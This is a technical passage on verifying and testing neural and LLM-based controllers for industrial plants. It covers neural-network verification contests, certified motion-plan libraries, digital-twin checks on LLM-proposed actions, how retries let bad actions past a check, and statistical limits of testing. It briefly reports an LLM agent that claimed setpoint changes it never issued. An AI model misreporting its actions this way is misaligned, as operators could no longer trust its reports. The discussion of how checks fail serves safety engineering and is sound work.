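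*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an annual competition for this kind of check. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each problem concerned small changes to a single photograph. On two vision transformers of only about 70,000 parameters, the same tool solved 125 of 200 problems. Transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, combine their inputs in ways that are harder to enclose between straight lines. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the organisers of the transformer test had removed the images that a simple method could already verify, but parameter count alone evidently does not show whether a proof is feasible.

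The competition also exposed errors in the verifiers. Each of the 50 problems in one set had a hidden counterexample, so no correct tool could prove any of them. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of the problems and CORA for 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a rule on one machine but not on another, because the hardware rounded numbers differently. The tool and arithmetic behind a proof about a network therefore need the same scrutiny as those behind a proof about PLC code.

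### What a generative model adds

The quadrotor controller that every tool failed to verify has roughly 9,000 parameters. Qwen-3, the best model in the heated-box experiment, has 14 billion, about 1.5 million times as many. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) keeps its networks small because errors in the bounds accumulate and verification takes more computation as networks grow.

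Randomness, as well as size, makes these controllers hard to verify. Diffusion and flow-matching models, which generate images or motion plans, usually start from random noise and refine it in steps. A verifier can treat the noise as one more input, but that input must have a limited range, and the normally distributed noise these models usually use can take any value. Cutting off the extremes makes a proof possible, but the proof doesn't cover the small probability that the noise falls outside the chosen range.

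LLMs pose a more basic difficulty. An LLM gives every token a nonzero probability, so if the sampler may draw any token, every reply is possible. A proof about all cases then can't establish anything beyond what the reply format and the permitted range already guarantee. An engineer can avoid this by always taking the most likely token, but the verifier must then prove which token that is for every input in the set, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. If the bounds leave only two candidates at each of 50 steps, the verifier must follow about $10^{15}$ replies.

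The set of inputs is also hard to define. "All levels from 1.5 to 2.5 m" is easy to write down, but "all reasonable descriptions of a leaking pump" is not. One VNN-COMP benchmark works around this for text by using a language model to convert a sentence and paraphrases of it into lists of 30 numbers. The proof covers the smallest box around those lists. The verified network is a small classifier that takes the numbers as input, so the proof does not cover the language model. The box may also miss paraphrases that nobody generated, and may contain points that match no sentence.

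*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a trained model that generates one image for each state. The proof then holds for the generated images, which may differ from those a real camera takes through steam or a dirty lens.

Finally, updating the model voids the proof, just as editing PLC code voids a proof about that code. Each update therefore requires a new proof, which is a serious problem only if verification takes weeks rather than a few minutes.

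An engineer can still check every input in very narrow cases. Suppose the prompt for the tank contains only the level, rounded to the nearest centimetre, from 0 to 4.00 m, so there are 401 possible prompts. At 34 seconds per reply, the average that Vyas and Mercangöz measured on their heaters, collecting every answer with random sampling switched off would take less than four hours. The engineer could check the answers, store them in a table and let the PLC use the table instead of the model. But if the prompt included two more readings with 401 possible values each, there would be 64 million prompts, and collecting the answers one at a time would take about 70 years.

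### What two recent results cover

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to verifying a generative controller. The controller is a flow-matching model that turns camera images into a short sequence of robot movements, and the paper examines how much those movements change if the camera shifts slightly. A large network first reduces each image to a few numbers, called features. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compute bounds only for the small network that turns these features into movements, and they train it to keep the bounds narrow. The model starts its refinement from the image features, so there is no random noise to bound.

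The guarantee they report comes from sampling. They run the controller from many starting situations, each with one random camera shift, and record the largest change in any commanded movement. With 99 runs, there is at least a 95% probability that the change in a new run will not exceed the 95th smallest recorded value, provided that the new situation and camera shift come from the same distribution. This value is a useful measure of how sensitive the controller is, but it does not show that the original movement was safe or that the robot avoids a collision.

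*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks individual actions instead. An LLM agent describes all the valid actions for a task in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The system picks one of these actions and checks it against the description before the robot moves. The check covers only what the description states, so if the description omits that a mug is full, tipping it may count as valid. The method doesn't limit what the agent might write next time, and in that respect it resembles a runtime guard more than a proof about the controller.

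### Verifying stored plans instead

A more practical approach is to let the generative model propose a plan, fix that plan, and verify a small controller that follows it. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, developed such a method for vehicles and call it SaGe-MP. It works as follows:

1. Draw a plan from the generative model, in the form of a list of positions for the next 100 or so time steps. Discard it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
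2. Give the plan to a neural tracking controller with at most 100 neurons. It compares the vehicle's state with the next few points of the plan and steers towards them. The same tracker serves for many plans.
3. Chain the tracker and the vehicle's equations together over the whole plan. The plan is now just a list of constants, so the only unknowns are the starting state and the disturbances, both within stated limits.
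4. Compute linear bounds for the whole chain. If the reachable set avoids every obstacle and ends inside the goal, store the plan together with its set.
5. During operation, ask the generative model for a new plan, find the stored plan closest to it, and follow the stored one.

The proof doesn't depend on the generator's internal structure, so the generator can be any size, but the tracker has to be small. When Nath and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to a planner with three layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit even though the simulated paths stayed close together.

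The simulated tests used diffusion and flow-matching planners on a quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane. Of 126 diffusion plans, 78.5% were safe when the vehicle executed them directly and 94.4% when the tracker followed them. For 108 flow-matching plans, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. With stored plans, every run from the chosen starting region is safe in the model. The difference was larger when Gemini 2.5 Pro drew paths from a picture of the scene. Only 16% of 50 attempts were safe with the tracker alone, compared with all runs on certified plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and a current one would probably draw better paths. The method discards every plan it cannot certify, so the 100% figures don't show that the generator improved.

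Proofs for the planar quadcopter took about two minutes on average, and one for a full three-dimensional quadcopter with 12 state variables took 36 minutes. Every tool failed on the ARCH-COMP quadrotor, but that problem has a different goal, a different controller and a wider range of starting states. Its three position and three velocity variables can each start anywhere within ±0.4, while the SaGe-MP proof allows only ±0.1 m in position and fixes everything else at the start.

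Two demonstrations on a real wheeled robot also used paths from Gemini. In one, the robot had to avoid all the food on the floor, and in the other, drive over a burger and avoid the rest. It stayed inside the computed set both times. This is encouraging, especially because the tracker had trained only on plans from a different generator, but two runs are little evidence of how well the equations match the robot.

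In another test, a million random simulations of one plan produced only seven collisions, while the computed set immediately overlapped the obstacle. The seven simulated collisions prove the plan unsafe. The overlap alone is inconclusive, like the result for the tank, although the paper presents it as certifying that a collision is possible.

How many plans does a library need? If the generator has probability $p$ of drawing a plan close enough to the one it wants now, then

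$$C \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

draws are enough to have a suitable plan in store with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The result assumes that there are no random disturbances and that the tracker can safely follow all the nearby plans. For 95% confidence and $p$ = 5%, 60 draws suffice. For a rare manoeuvre with $p$ = 0.1%, the library needs about 3,000 draws, or roughly four days of computing at two minutes each. If an obstacle moves, nobody has to repeat this work, because checking the stored sets against a new layout took about 0.12 seconds.

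The certificates cover only the stored plans, from the stated starting states, under known equations and limited disturbances. They do not cover new plans that the generator produces. They remain valid after the generator is updated, because it now only selects from the library. Its proposals may resemble the stored plans less closely after an update, which would make the system less useful without reducing its safety.

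An engineer could apply the same idea to the tank by storing verified filling schedules and letting a small controller follow them. But none of the experiments involved an industrial process, and the method may be poorly suited to fault recovery. It covers a blocked outlet only if someone included that among the disturbances beforehand. The main reason to use a generative controller is that it can respond to situations nobody planned for, and the library has no certified plan for those.

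## What does a pass in the digital twin show about one proposed action?

When no stored plan covers a fault, researchers often let the generative controller propose a new action, and they test it on the digital twin before it reaches the plant. A simulation proves much less than a reachable set does, but it takes seconds and works with a generator of any size.

### From a detected fault to an approved action

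The scheme that Vyas and colleagues tested on a simulated reactor is typical. The reaction gives off heat, and coolant in a jacket around the vessel removes it. One of the faults is fouling, where heat passes less and less easily into the coolant. The cooling valve opens further to compensate until it can open no more, and the temperature keeps rising. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Monitoring software, which uses no LLM, compares the measurements with their normal ranges and reports the type of fault.
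2. The LLM receives the readings, the fault and an extract from a database of plant knowledge, and proposes new setpoints for temperature, level and inflow.
3. The twin starts from the estimated current state, with the same fault switched on, and simulates what the proposed setpoints would do.
4. Deterministic code checks the simulated trace against interlocks and operating limits. It also checks recovery time, overshoot and how fast the actuators move.
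5. If the trace passes, the ordinary control loops receive the new setpoints. If it fails, the LLM receives a message that names the violated limits, and it tries again.
6. After five retries without a pass, a fixed fallback takes over.

Lowering the inflow is a good response to fouling because the reaction then produces less heat, although the plant also makes less product. If the controller lowered only the temperature setpoint, the twin would show that the cooling cannot reach it, even though the change might look reasonable.

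Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the check as a function:

$$z = V(x, a, K, M)$$

Here $z$ is the verdict, $x$ the estimated state, $a$ the proposed action, $K$ the stored plant knowledge and $M$ a model of the plant, which can be a state machine or a simulation. A check against a state machine takes almost no computation and catches cases where the LLM refers to a route or valve that doesn't exist. It misses anything that depends on dynamics, such as a temperature that the cooling can't reach. A simulation catches those cases but takes longer.

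The function does not include the LLM, so an action gets the same verdict whatever produced it. A pass can be no more reliable than $x$, $K$ and $M$.

### Success rates on two simulated plants

Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, tested an early version of the loop on a single fault, a clogged pipe in a simulated mixing unit with four tanks. The right response is to raise the pump power. They described the unit to the LLM in three ways and counted how many of 15 expected actions it got right. GPT-4o got all 15 with one retry when given a plain text description, 14 with five retries when given engineering diagrams, and 12 with six retries when given the simulation's source code. GPT-4o-mini got 13, 13 and 12, with six to ten retries. These figures appear to come from one run per combination, since the researchers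 set the sampling temperature to zero to avoid repeating runs.

In the later study, Vyas and colleagues ran each of eight faults ten times with each of two models:

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: pump degradation | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: clogged pipe | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: sensor fault | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
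| Mixing unit: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **Mixing unit, total as published** | **60 of 60** | **51 of 60** |
| Reactor: fouling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: pump degradation | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| **Reactor, total** | **28 of 30** | **23 of 30** |

The runs for the five mixing faults add up to 50, but the published total is 60. The other ten are probably the fault-free runs the researchers did with each model beforehand. If so, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of 50 runs with a fault, or 82% instead of the published 85%. The paper's discussion also reports 100% success for GPT-4.1-mini across all scenarios, but the model achieved that only on the mixing unit.

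GPT-4o-mini tended to repeat its mistakes. When a sensor had failed but the main pipe was fine, it kept choosing the unnecessary bypass route and then carried out that plan without error. When the cooling valve was stuck, it kept proposing setpoints that did not bring the reactor back within limits in the simulation. The published percentages imply that retries fixed four of the nine runs that needed them under pump degradation, two of six under the sensor fault, and none of six with the stuck valve. GPT-4.1-mini solved the stuck-valve case every time, after about two retries on average.

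A run that ended in the fallback counted as a failure, even if the plant stayed safe. The success rates therefore measure how often the LLM found an action that the check accepted, not how often the check accepted a bad action. The experiments were poorly suited to measuring bad acceptances because both plants were simulations. In the version of the reactor that accompanies the tutorial, the simulated plant is also the twin, so the twin's predictions cannot be wrong.

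A complete run on the mixing unit took 33 seconds on average with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 with GPT-4o-mini. On the reactor, the averages were 52 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 43 with GPT-4o-mini. Each LLM call took only two or three seconds, and most of the time went to database queries, simulation, checking and retries. With delays this long, the PLC in the tank example would have to reduce the inflow while waiting for an approved action.

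Both models are far behind those of late 2026, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. A better LLM would propose fewer bad actions but would not change what the twin can check.

### One trajectory, one state, one fault

A pass means that one simulated trajectory, from one estimated state and under one modelled fault, stayed within the rules that someone wrote down. The tank shows how much this leaves out. Suppose the gauge reads 3.3 m and the monitoring software reports a partly clogged outlet that still lets out 0.015 cubic metres per second. The LLM proposes full inflow for the next minute. The twin predicts a level of 3.45 m, well below the limit of 4.0 m, and the action passes. But the gauge might read 0.2 m too low, or the outlet might be completely blocked:

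| True starting level (m) | True outflow (m³/s) | Level after one minute (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.015 | 3.45 |
| 3.3 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 3.5 | 0.015 | 3.65 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 4.10 |

The twin simulated only the top row. Either error alone would be harmless, but together they take the tank past its limit.

A pass also depends on how long the simulation runs. Even if the gauge and the diagnosis are right, five minutes of full inflow would bring the level to 4.05 m, and a one-minute simulation would not show it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating LLM advice to plant operators, fixes the minimum simulation time for each plant so that the LLM cannot choose a shorter one. Its verdict means only that one proposed action passed or failed one version of a plant's rules, and does not establish that the LLM, the rules or the plant is safe. The framework scores the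 diagnosis separately from the action, because an LLM can identify the fault correctly and still propose something that breaks a procedure. An LLM can also act safely on an incomplete diagnosis if it holds the plant steady and calls an operator.

The estimated state can also go out of date while the loop runs. Vyas and Mercangöz saw this when the LLM had to hold the average temperature of their two laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. Whenever the check rejected a proposal, the heaters kept running at the old power, so the temperatures had changed by the time the LLM answered again. The new readings conflicted with what the LLM had been told to expect, which often led to more retries. The average decision took 34 seconds on the heaters and 12 seconds on the twin, which the researchers could pause.

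The heater prompts also had the LLM itself predict the temperature after 30 seconds. In one published comparison it predicted 309.5 kelvin, while the heat equations gave 306.2. An LLM that makes this mistake when choosing an action will probably repeat it when predicting the result, so the simulation should be separate from the LLM.

Vyas and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit, which is that the twin can check an action only against faults that someone has already modelled. This is a problem for a method meant to deal with unforeseen faults. Gill and colleagues set out to handle "unknown fault types", but the clogged pipe was unknown only to the LLM, since the simulation already had a setting for it. If a new fault occurs, the twin can simulate only the closest fault it has, or a healthy plant, so a pass may mean very little.

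### A perfect twin does not save every run

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested a twin that matched the plant exactly, using a larger simulated plant made up of a reactor followed by a distillation column. It compared four ways of checking the LLM's actions: the twin, an LLM acting as judge, fixed rules with a prediction of the consequences, and fixed rules without one. In the baseline, the only check was whether the plant could execute the action.

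Without any intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 fault scenarios. With checked proposals from GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, it stopped in between five and eight. In four scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling in the condenser, the researchers found no single action that would have kept the plant running. Better checking could not have prevented those stops, though a sequence of actions might have.

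With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when nothing checked the model's proposals, in 7 when fixed rules checked them, and in 15 when an LLM judged them. A poor check can make things worse because it may reject a good action while the fault continues. Engineers therefore need to know how often a check rejects good actions as well as how often it passes bad ones.

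### Varying the simulation

A better check would simulate each action several times, with different starting states, faults and plant parameters. For the tank, it could simulate all four cases in the table and reject full inflow because of the last one. The LLM could then propose a lower inflow, and anything up to about 0.0167 cubic metres per second would pass.

The last row alone is enough here, because a higher starting level or a smaller outflow always gives a higher final level. If the worst combination stays below 4.0 m, that proves every other combination in the ranges does too. In a reactor, where temperature, level and reaction rate affect each other, the worst combination may lie inside the ranges, and a few simulations can miss it. Working out how much a larger number of passes would prove requires statistics.

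Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, built varied simulations into their check. Roll-to-roll machines pull a continuous strip of material, such as plastic film, over a series of rollers, and the wrong tension wrinkles or damages it. An LLM adjusts the tension controller, and each adjustment must pass three tests in simulation before it reaches the machine:

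- Motor torques, and the speed at which they change, stay within limits.
- The controller performs better than it does now.
- The largest tracking error stays below a tolerance even when physical parameters vary within a chosen range.

The scheme is meant for hardware, but the "real" machine in the experiments was a second simulation with different parameters, and hardware tests are still to come. The starting controller had a typical tension error of 0.38 newtons in the design simulation and 2.36 newtons on the stand-in machine. Two rounds of adjustments reduced the error on the stand-in to 1.04 newtons. The initial sixfold increase in error between the two simulations shows that the chosen range must be wide enough to include the real machine.

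Engineers can also use the prediction after approving the action. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend comparing the plant with the simulated trajectory while a slow action is under way. In the tank example, the twin predicts that the level will rise by 2.5 cm in the first ten seconds. If the outlet is completely blocked, the level rises by 10 cm instead, and the PLC can close the valve long before the minute is over. The comparison would also reveal a stuck gauge, because the reading would not rise. But it would miss a gauge that always reads 0.2 m too low, because that gauge would still show the predicted rise.

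### How retrying weakens the check

Retries give the LLM more chances to find a good action, but they also give bad actions more chances to get past the check. Suppose that a share $b$ of proposals are bad, that the check wrongly passes a bad one with probability $f$, and that it always passes a good one. Each attempt then ends the loop with probability $s = bf + (1-b)$. If the attempts are independent, the probability that a bad action reaches the plant within $n$ attempts is

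$$P_n = \frac{bf}{s}\,\big(1 - (1-s)^n\big)$$

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula for the probability of ending up with a correct answer. With a check that wrongly passes 2% of bad proposals, it gives:

| Share of bad proposals | One attempt | Six attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.9% | 9.6% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

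In the top row, six attempts end with a good action 25% of the time and with the fallback 65% of the time. Although the check catches 98% of bad proposals, more than a quarter of the actions it approves are bad because good proposals are so rare. Allowing six attempts instead of one makes it more likely that the check approves something, but doesn't change this fraction.

Retrying hardly matters when most proposals are good, so better models greatly reduce the problem. But the problem remains serious for unusual faults, where even a strong model may be wrong most of the time.

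In practice, an LLM's repeated attempts are not independent. In a separate experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz asked LLMs to find a path from a fault state to normal operation through random state machines. (The abstract gives 180 machines, but the tables cover ten sizes with 20 machines each, which makes 200.) The check was exact because software can follow the path. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid path within five retries. On the two largest sizes, Llama 3.2 was right in 25% of cases at the first attempt and in 30% after five retries. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 25% chance, at least one of the six would have succeeded 82% of the time. Llama 3.2 mostly repeated paths it had already tried, although the prompts included an instruction to avoid them.

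The check's errors are also correlated, which can make retrying less dangerous than the formula suggests. Suppose the twin simulates the wrong fault in 2% of incidents and then passes every action, while in the other 98% it catches every bad one. If 95% of proposals are bad, a bad action gets through in 1.9% of incidents. Allowing more retries doesn't change this figure, because the twin accepts the first proposal whenever it has the wrong fault.

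Other effects make retrying more dangerous. A rejection message that includes how far the level exceeded its limit helps the LLM find an action just inside the limit, where a small error in the twin is enough to cause a violation. Difficult cases also need more attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied LLMs that kept writing programs until one passed a set of tests. Programs from weaker models and programs for harder tasks were more likely to pass despite being wrong. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and sometimes zero. The models are old, but the reasoning applies to any imperfect check.

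The top row of the table shows how the best number of attempts can be zero. Each attempt is about 2.6 times as likely to end in a good action as in a bad one (5% against 1.9%). The plant is better off going straight to the fallback if, compared with the fallback, a bad action would do more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a good one would avoid. This is likely when the fallback is an orderly shutdown and a bad action could rupture a vessel.

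Adding a second LLM as a judge may help less than hoped. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were marked correct by at least six of eight LLM judges.

### What happens when the attempts run out

Limiting attempts reduces the risk, and the limit need not be a fixed number. Vyas and colleagues suggest in their tutorial that the loop should stop when the same type of failure keeps recurring, since further attempts are unlikely to help. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes 14 runs in which LLM agents adjusted the temperature or humidity of a real chamber through a safety layer with fixed limits. The agents reached the target range in 12 runs. One of the other two ended after five refusals in a row, because the agent kept requesting changes after using up its total allowance. A total allowance is useful because small changes can each pass a check and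 still add up to a large one.

In a temperature run, the agent reported five setpoint changes over more than three hours, four of them with confirmed values, although it had issued no commands. A record of what happened should therefore come from the plant's own equipment, not from the LLM.

The fallback must also be something other than the rejected action. Gill and colleagues write that a safety system takes over when the retries run out, but their published algorithm sends the last rejected action to the plant. Similarly, Vyas and Mercangöz fell back on the LLM's last proposed path through a state machine and, for the heaters, on the best action found so far. This does little harm in a simulation or on a laboratory bench, but in a real plant it would remove the check whenever the LLM had failed every attempt. The later scheme of Vyas and colleagues avoids this by handing control to a fixed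 policy that does not depend on the LLM.

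## How much do many passed simulations prove?

Engineers can also use the twin to test the generative controller over a whole eight-hour shift. They let it run the simulated tank for thousands of shifts with different starting levels, demands and blockages, and count the shifts that end without an overflow. If every shift passes, the strength of the evidence depends on how the testers chose the shifts and on how rare failures must be.

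### What testers count

*Coverage* is a measure of how much a set of tests has exercised. Testers measure it in several ways:

| Coverage of | Example for the tank | What full coverage can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code branches | The PLC program has both opened and closed the valve | Errors that need particular values or timing |
| Combinations of conditions | Every combination of High, Request, Reset and Trip | Anything outside the logic, such as a slow valve |
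| Named scenarios | Blocked outlet, stuck gauge, failed pump | Scenarios that nobody listed |
| Regions of the state space | Starting levels from 0 to 4 m in steps of 0.1 m | Failures between the tested points |
| Probability of occurrence | Shifts drawn as often as they occur in operation | Rare failures |

Code coverage suits ordinary PLC programs, but even there it is a weak measure. The two-line interlock has no branches, so a single scan runs all of it, yet that scan exposes the swapped lines only if High and Request are both on while Trip is off. Code coverage is nearly useless for an LLM because the difference between a good command and a bad one lies in the model's parameters. The software that runs the model does much the same arithmetic for every prompt, so one reply exercises almost all of the code.

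Named scenarios are easy to explain to a plant manager, and the fault experiments on the mixing unit and the reactor used them. But a scenario usually covers only one point in a large range of conditions. A cooling valve stuck at 10% may need a different response from one stuck at 40%, and a list with one entry for "stuck valve" covers only the simulated setting.

Testing every region of the state space would fix this if there were few variables. Ten values for each of two variables make 100 runs. With 12 variables, as many as the quadrotor's state has, the grid has $10^{12}$ runs, which would take about 32,000 years at one second each. Testers can avoid most of these runs by covering only pairs, so that each value of one variable occurs with each value of every other variable in some run. For 12 variables with ten values each, 121 well-chosen runs are enough. However, the overflow in the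 earlier tank example needed a high level, a gauge that reads too low, a blocked outlet and a command for full inflow, all at once. A set of tests can cover every pair of these conditions without combining all four.

Another option is to spread a limited number of tests evenly. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends this when nobody knows where the failures are, since testing only the hardest tasks can miss them. The approach assumes that failing cases lie close together, so a new test far from all the passed ones has the best chance of finding a failure. This is plausible for a tank but less so for an LLM, where a small change in a prompt's wording can change the command.

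### The failure-free test bound

Coverage by probability avoids the problem of dimensions. Suppose the testers draw each shift at random, just as shifts occur in operation, and the controller fails in a proportion $p$ of them. The chance that $n$ independent shifts all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, the testers need enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

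$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The formula gives 299 runs for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Roughly, $n$ passes rule out failure rates above $3/n$. The formula does not depend on the number of variables, so 299 runs are enough whether the plant has one variable or a thousand.

The 95% refers to the test method. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% or higher would pass all 299 runs at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

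The same formula puts the perfect scores from the fault-handling experiments in proportion:

| Result | Failure rates it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 passes in 10 runs | up to 26% |
| 60 passes in 60 runs | up to 4.9% |
| 500 passes in 500 runs | up to 0.6% |

GPT-4.1-mini's ten recoveries out of ten from a clogged pipe are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in four. Its 60 out of 60 on the mixing unit are better evidence, but only about the average over that mix of situations. Each fault was still tested only ten times. The runs measured only whether the LLM found an acceptable action, so the bound applies more to how useful the controller is than to how dangerous it is.

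If the testers decide in advance to tolerate one failure, they need 473 runs instead of 299 to support the 1% claim. They cannot simply fix the prompt after a failure, discard the earlier results and start counting again, because with enough attempts even a poor controller will eventually get through 299 runs by luck.

### Very rare failures

For some safety functions, standards set limits such as $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour. If failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the testers need

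$$t \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{3.0}{10^{-7}} \approx 3 \times 10^7 \text{ hours}$$

without a failure, or some 3,400 years.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about safety-critical software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to $10^{10}$ hours between failures. Testers would wait on average 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

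Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over its first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time between failures the system had reached by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average reached by then. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find.

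Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should expect after a period of perfect operation. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the *prior*, and updates it as results come in. For an observer who starts with no information and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of a further $t$ hours without one is

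$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds of another 1,000 are even, and the probability of another million is about 0.1%. To conclude more from the same test, an observer needs a stronger prior and a justification for it. Engineers can often justify one for a steel beam, because a beam that holds twice its intended load will also hold the intended load. They have no equivalent overload test for software, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when a known stress gets too high.

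Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, which is relevant to industrial plants. If a system receives few inputs per hour and testers can run each one much faster than real time, the testing time becomes manageable. At a tenth of a second per test, the 1.1 million years fall to 1,900 years for a system with one input a minute, and to 16 months for a system with one input a day. They set such systems aside because their subject was fast real-time control, such as flight control.

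The tank controller is slow in this sense, since it makes one decision a minute. The required $3 \times 10^7$ hours therefore contain 1.8 billion decisions. A computer can simulate the tank almost instantly, but the LLM still has to produce a reply for each decision. At two seconds per reply, one copy of the model would need 114 years. A thousand copies would need about six weeks, which is expensive but conceivable.

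In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment is correct and whether the software that judges each run detects failures. They also noted that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although other writers often credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

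### Can prior knowledge shorten the test?

Several later papers look for priors that engineers could defend. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) starts from the possibility that the software has no faults. If careful development justifies, say, 90% confidence in that, then the probability of trouble-free operation is at least 90%, however long the software runs. Testing then only has to address the remaining 10% chance that the software has faults. The paper adds that flight tests need only support confidence in an aircraft type's first six months with a small fleet, not its whole lifetime. Those six months then become evidence for the next period.

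This reasoning fits generated PLC code quite well, because the code may plausibly contain no relevant fault once a model checker has proved the important rules. It is much less suited to an LLM that samples its commands, because any dangerous command that the reply format allows remains possible. The stepwise approach could still work if a failure during the first period of use would do little harm.

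The number of passes required also depends heavily on the choice of prior. In an example from Salako and Muhammad's (2025) *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, an assessor wants a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor starts with a flat prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability after $k$ passes is $(k+1)/(k+47)$, and 4,602 passes are enough. A more cautious assessor might state only the probability that the failure rate falls in each of three ranges, and must then allow for the worst prior that agrees with those three probabilities. Even when the probabilities come from the same flat prior, the requirement rises to 46,861 passes. After one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320, respectively.

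### Searching for failures

Most runs in random testing are far from any failure. Testers can instead search for failures, most commonly by *falsification*. An optimiser chooses a starting state and a pattern of disturbances, the twin simulates the result, and software computes the robustness margin. The optimiser uses the margin to choose the next run. If a partly blocked outlet raises the tank's peak level from 3.2 to 3.7 m, the margin falls from 0.8 to 0.3 m, and the optimiser tries more blockages like it. It stops as soon as the margin turns negative.

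Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried an LLM, GPT-5-mini, as the optimiser. They compared it with random testing and with the best tools from ARCH-COMP's 2025 falsification contest, on 21 specifications that are all known to be false. Three of the results show how different the methods can be:

| System and rule | Random testing | LLM search | FReaK |
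|---|---|---|---|
| Car with automatic transmission, speed limit | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, after 1 simulation | 10 of 10, after 4.8 |
| Same car, a rule about gear changes | 1 of 10, after 923 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, after 8.7 |
| Steam condenser with a neural controller | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, after 45.1 |

Each entry gives the number of searches that found a violation and the average number of simulations those searches needed. The limit per search was 1,500 simulations for random testing and FReaK, but 100 for the LLM to save money. FReaK learns a simplified model of the system, computes that model's reachable set, and uses it to pick the most promising input.

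The speed rule requires the car to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Full throttle with no braking breaks the rule, with a peak speed of 120.2. The LLM could identify the throttle input and tried full throttle with no braking first in every search. When the researchers gave a smaller model only numbered inputs, it needed 25 simulations on average to break the rule and failed once in ten searches.

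Random testing did not find this violation in 15,000 simulations. By the failure-free bound, this means that fewer than 0.02% of randomly drawn pedal movements break the rule. That conclusion is correct, but drivers don't move their pedals at random, and some hold the accelerator down.

The steam condenser is the closest of these systems to a process plant. A team using only random testing and the LLM search would have seen 16,000 simulations pass and might well have approved the controller. The LLM search still came first or joint first on 14 of the 21 specifications, but it never succeeded on four, including two of the gear rules. A gear is a whole number, so the margin stays constant over wide ranges of input and gives the optimiser no direction to follow.

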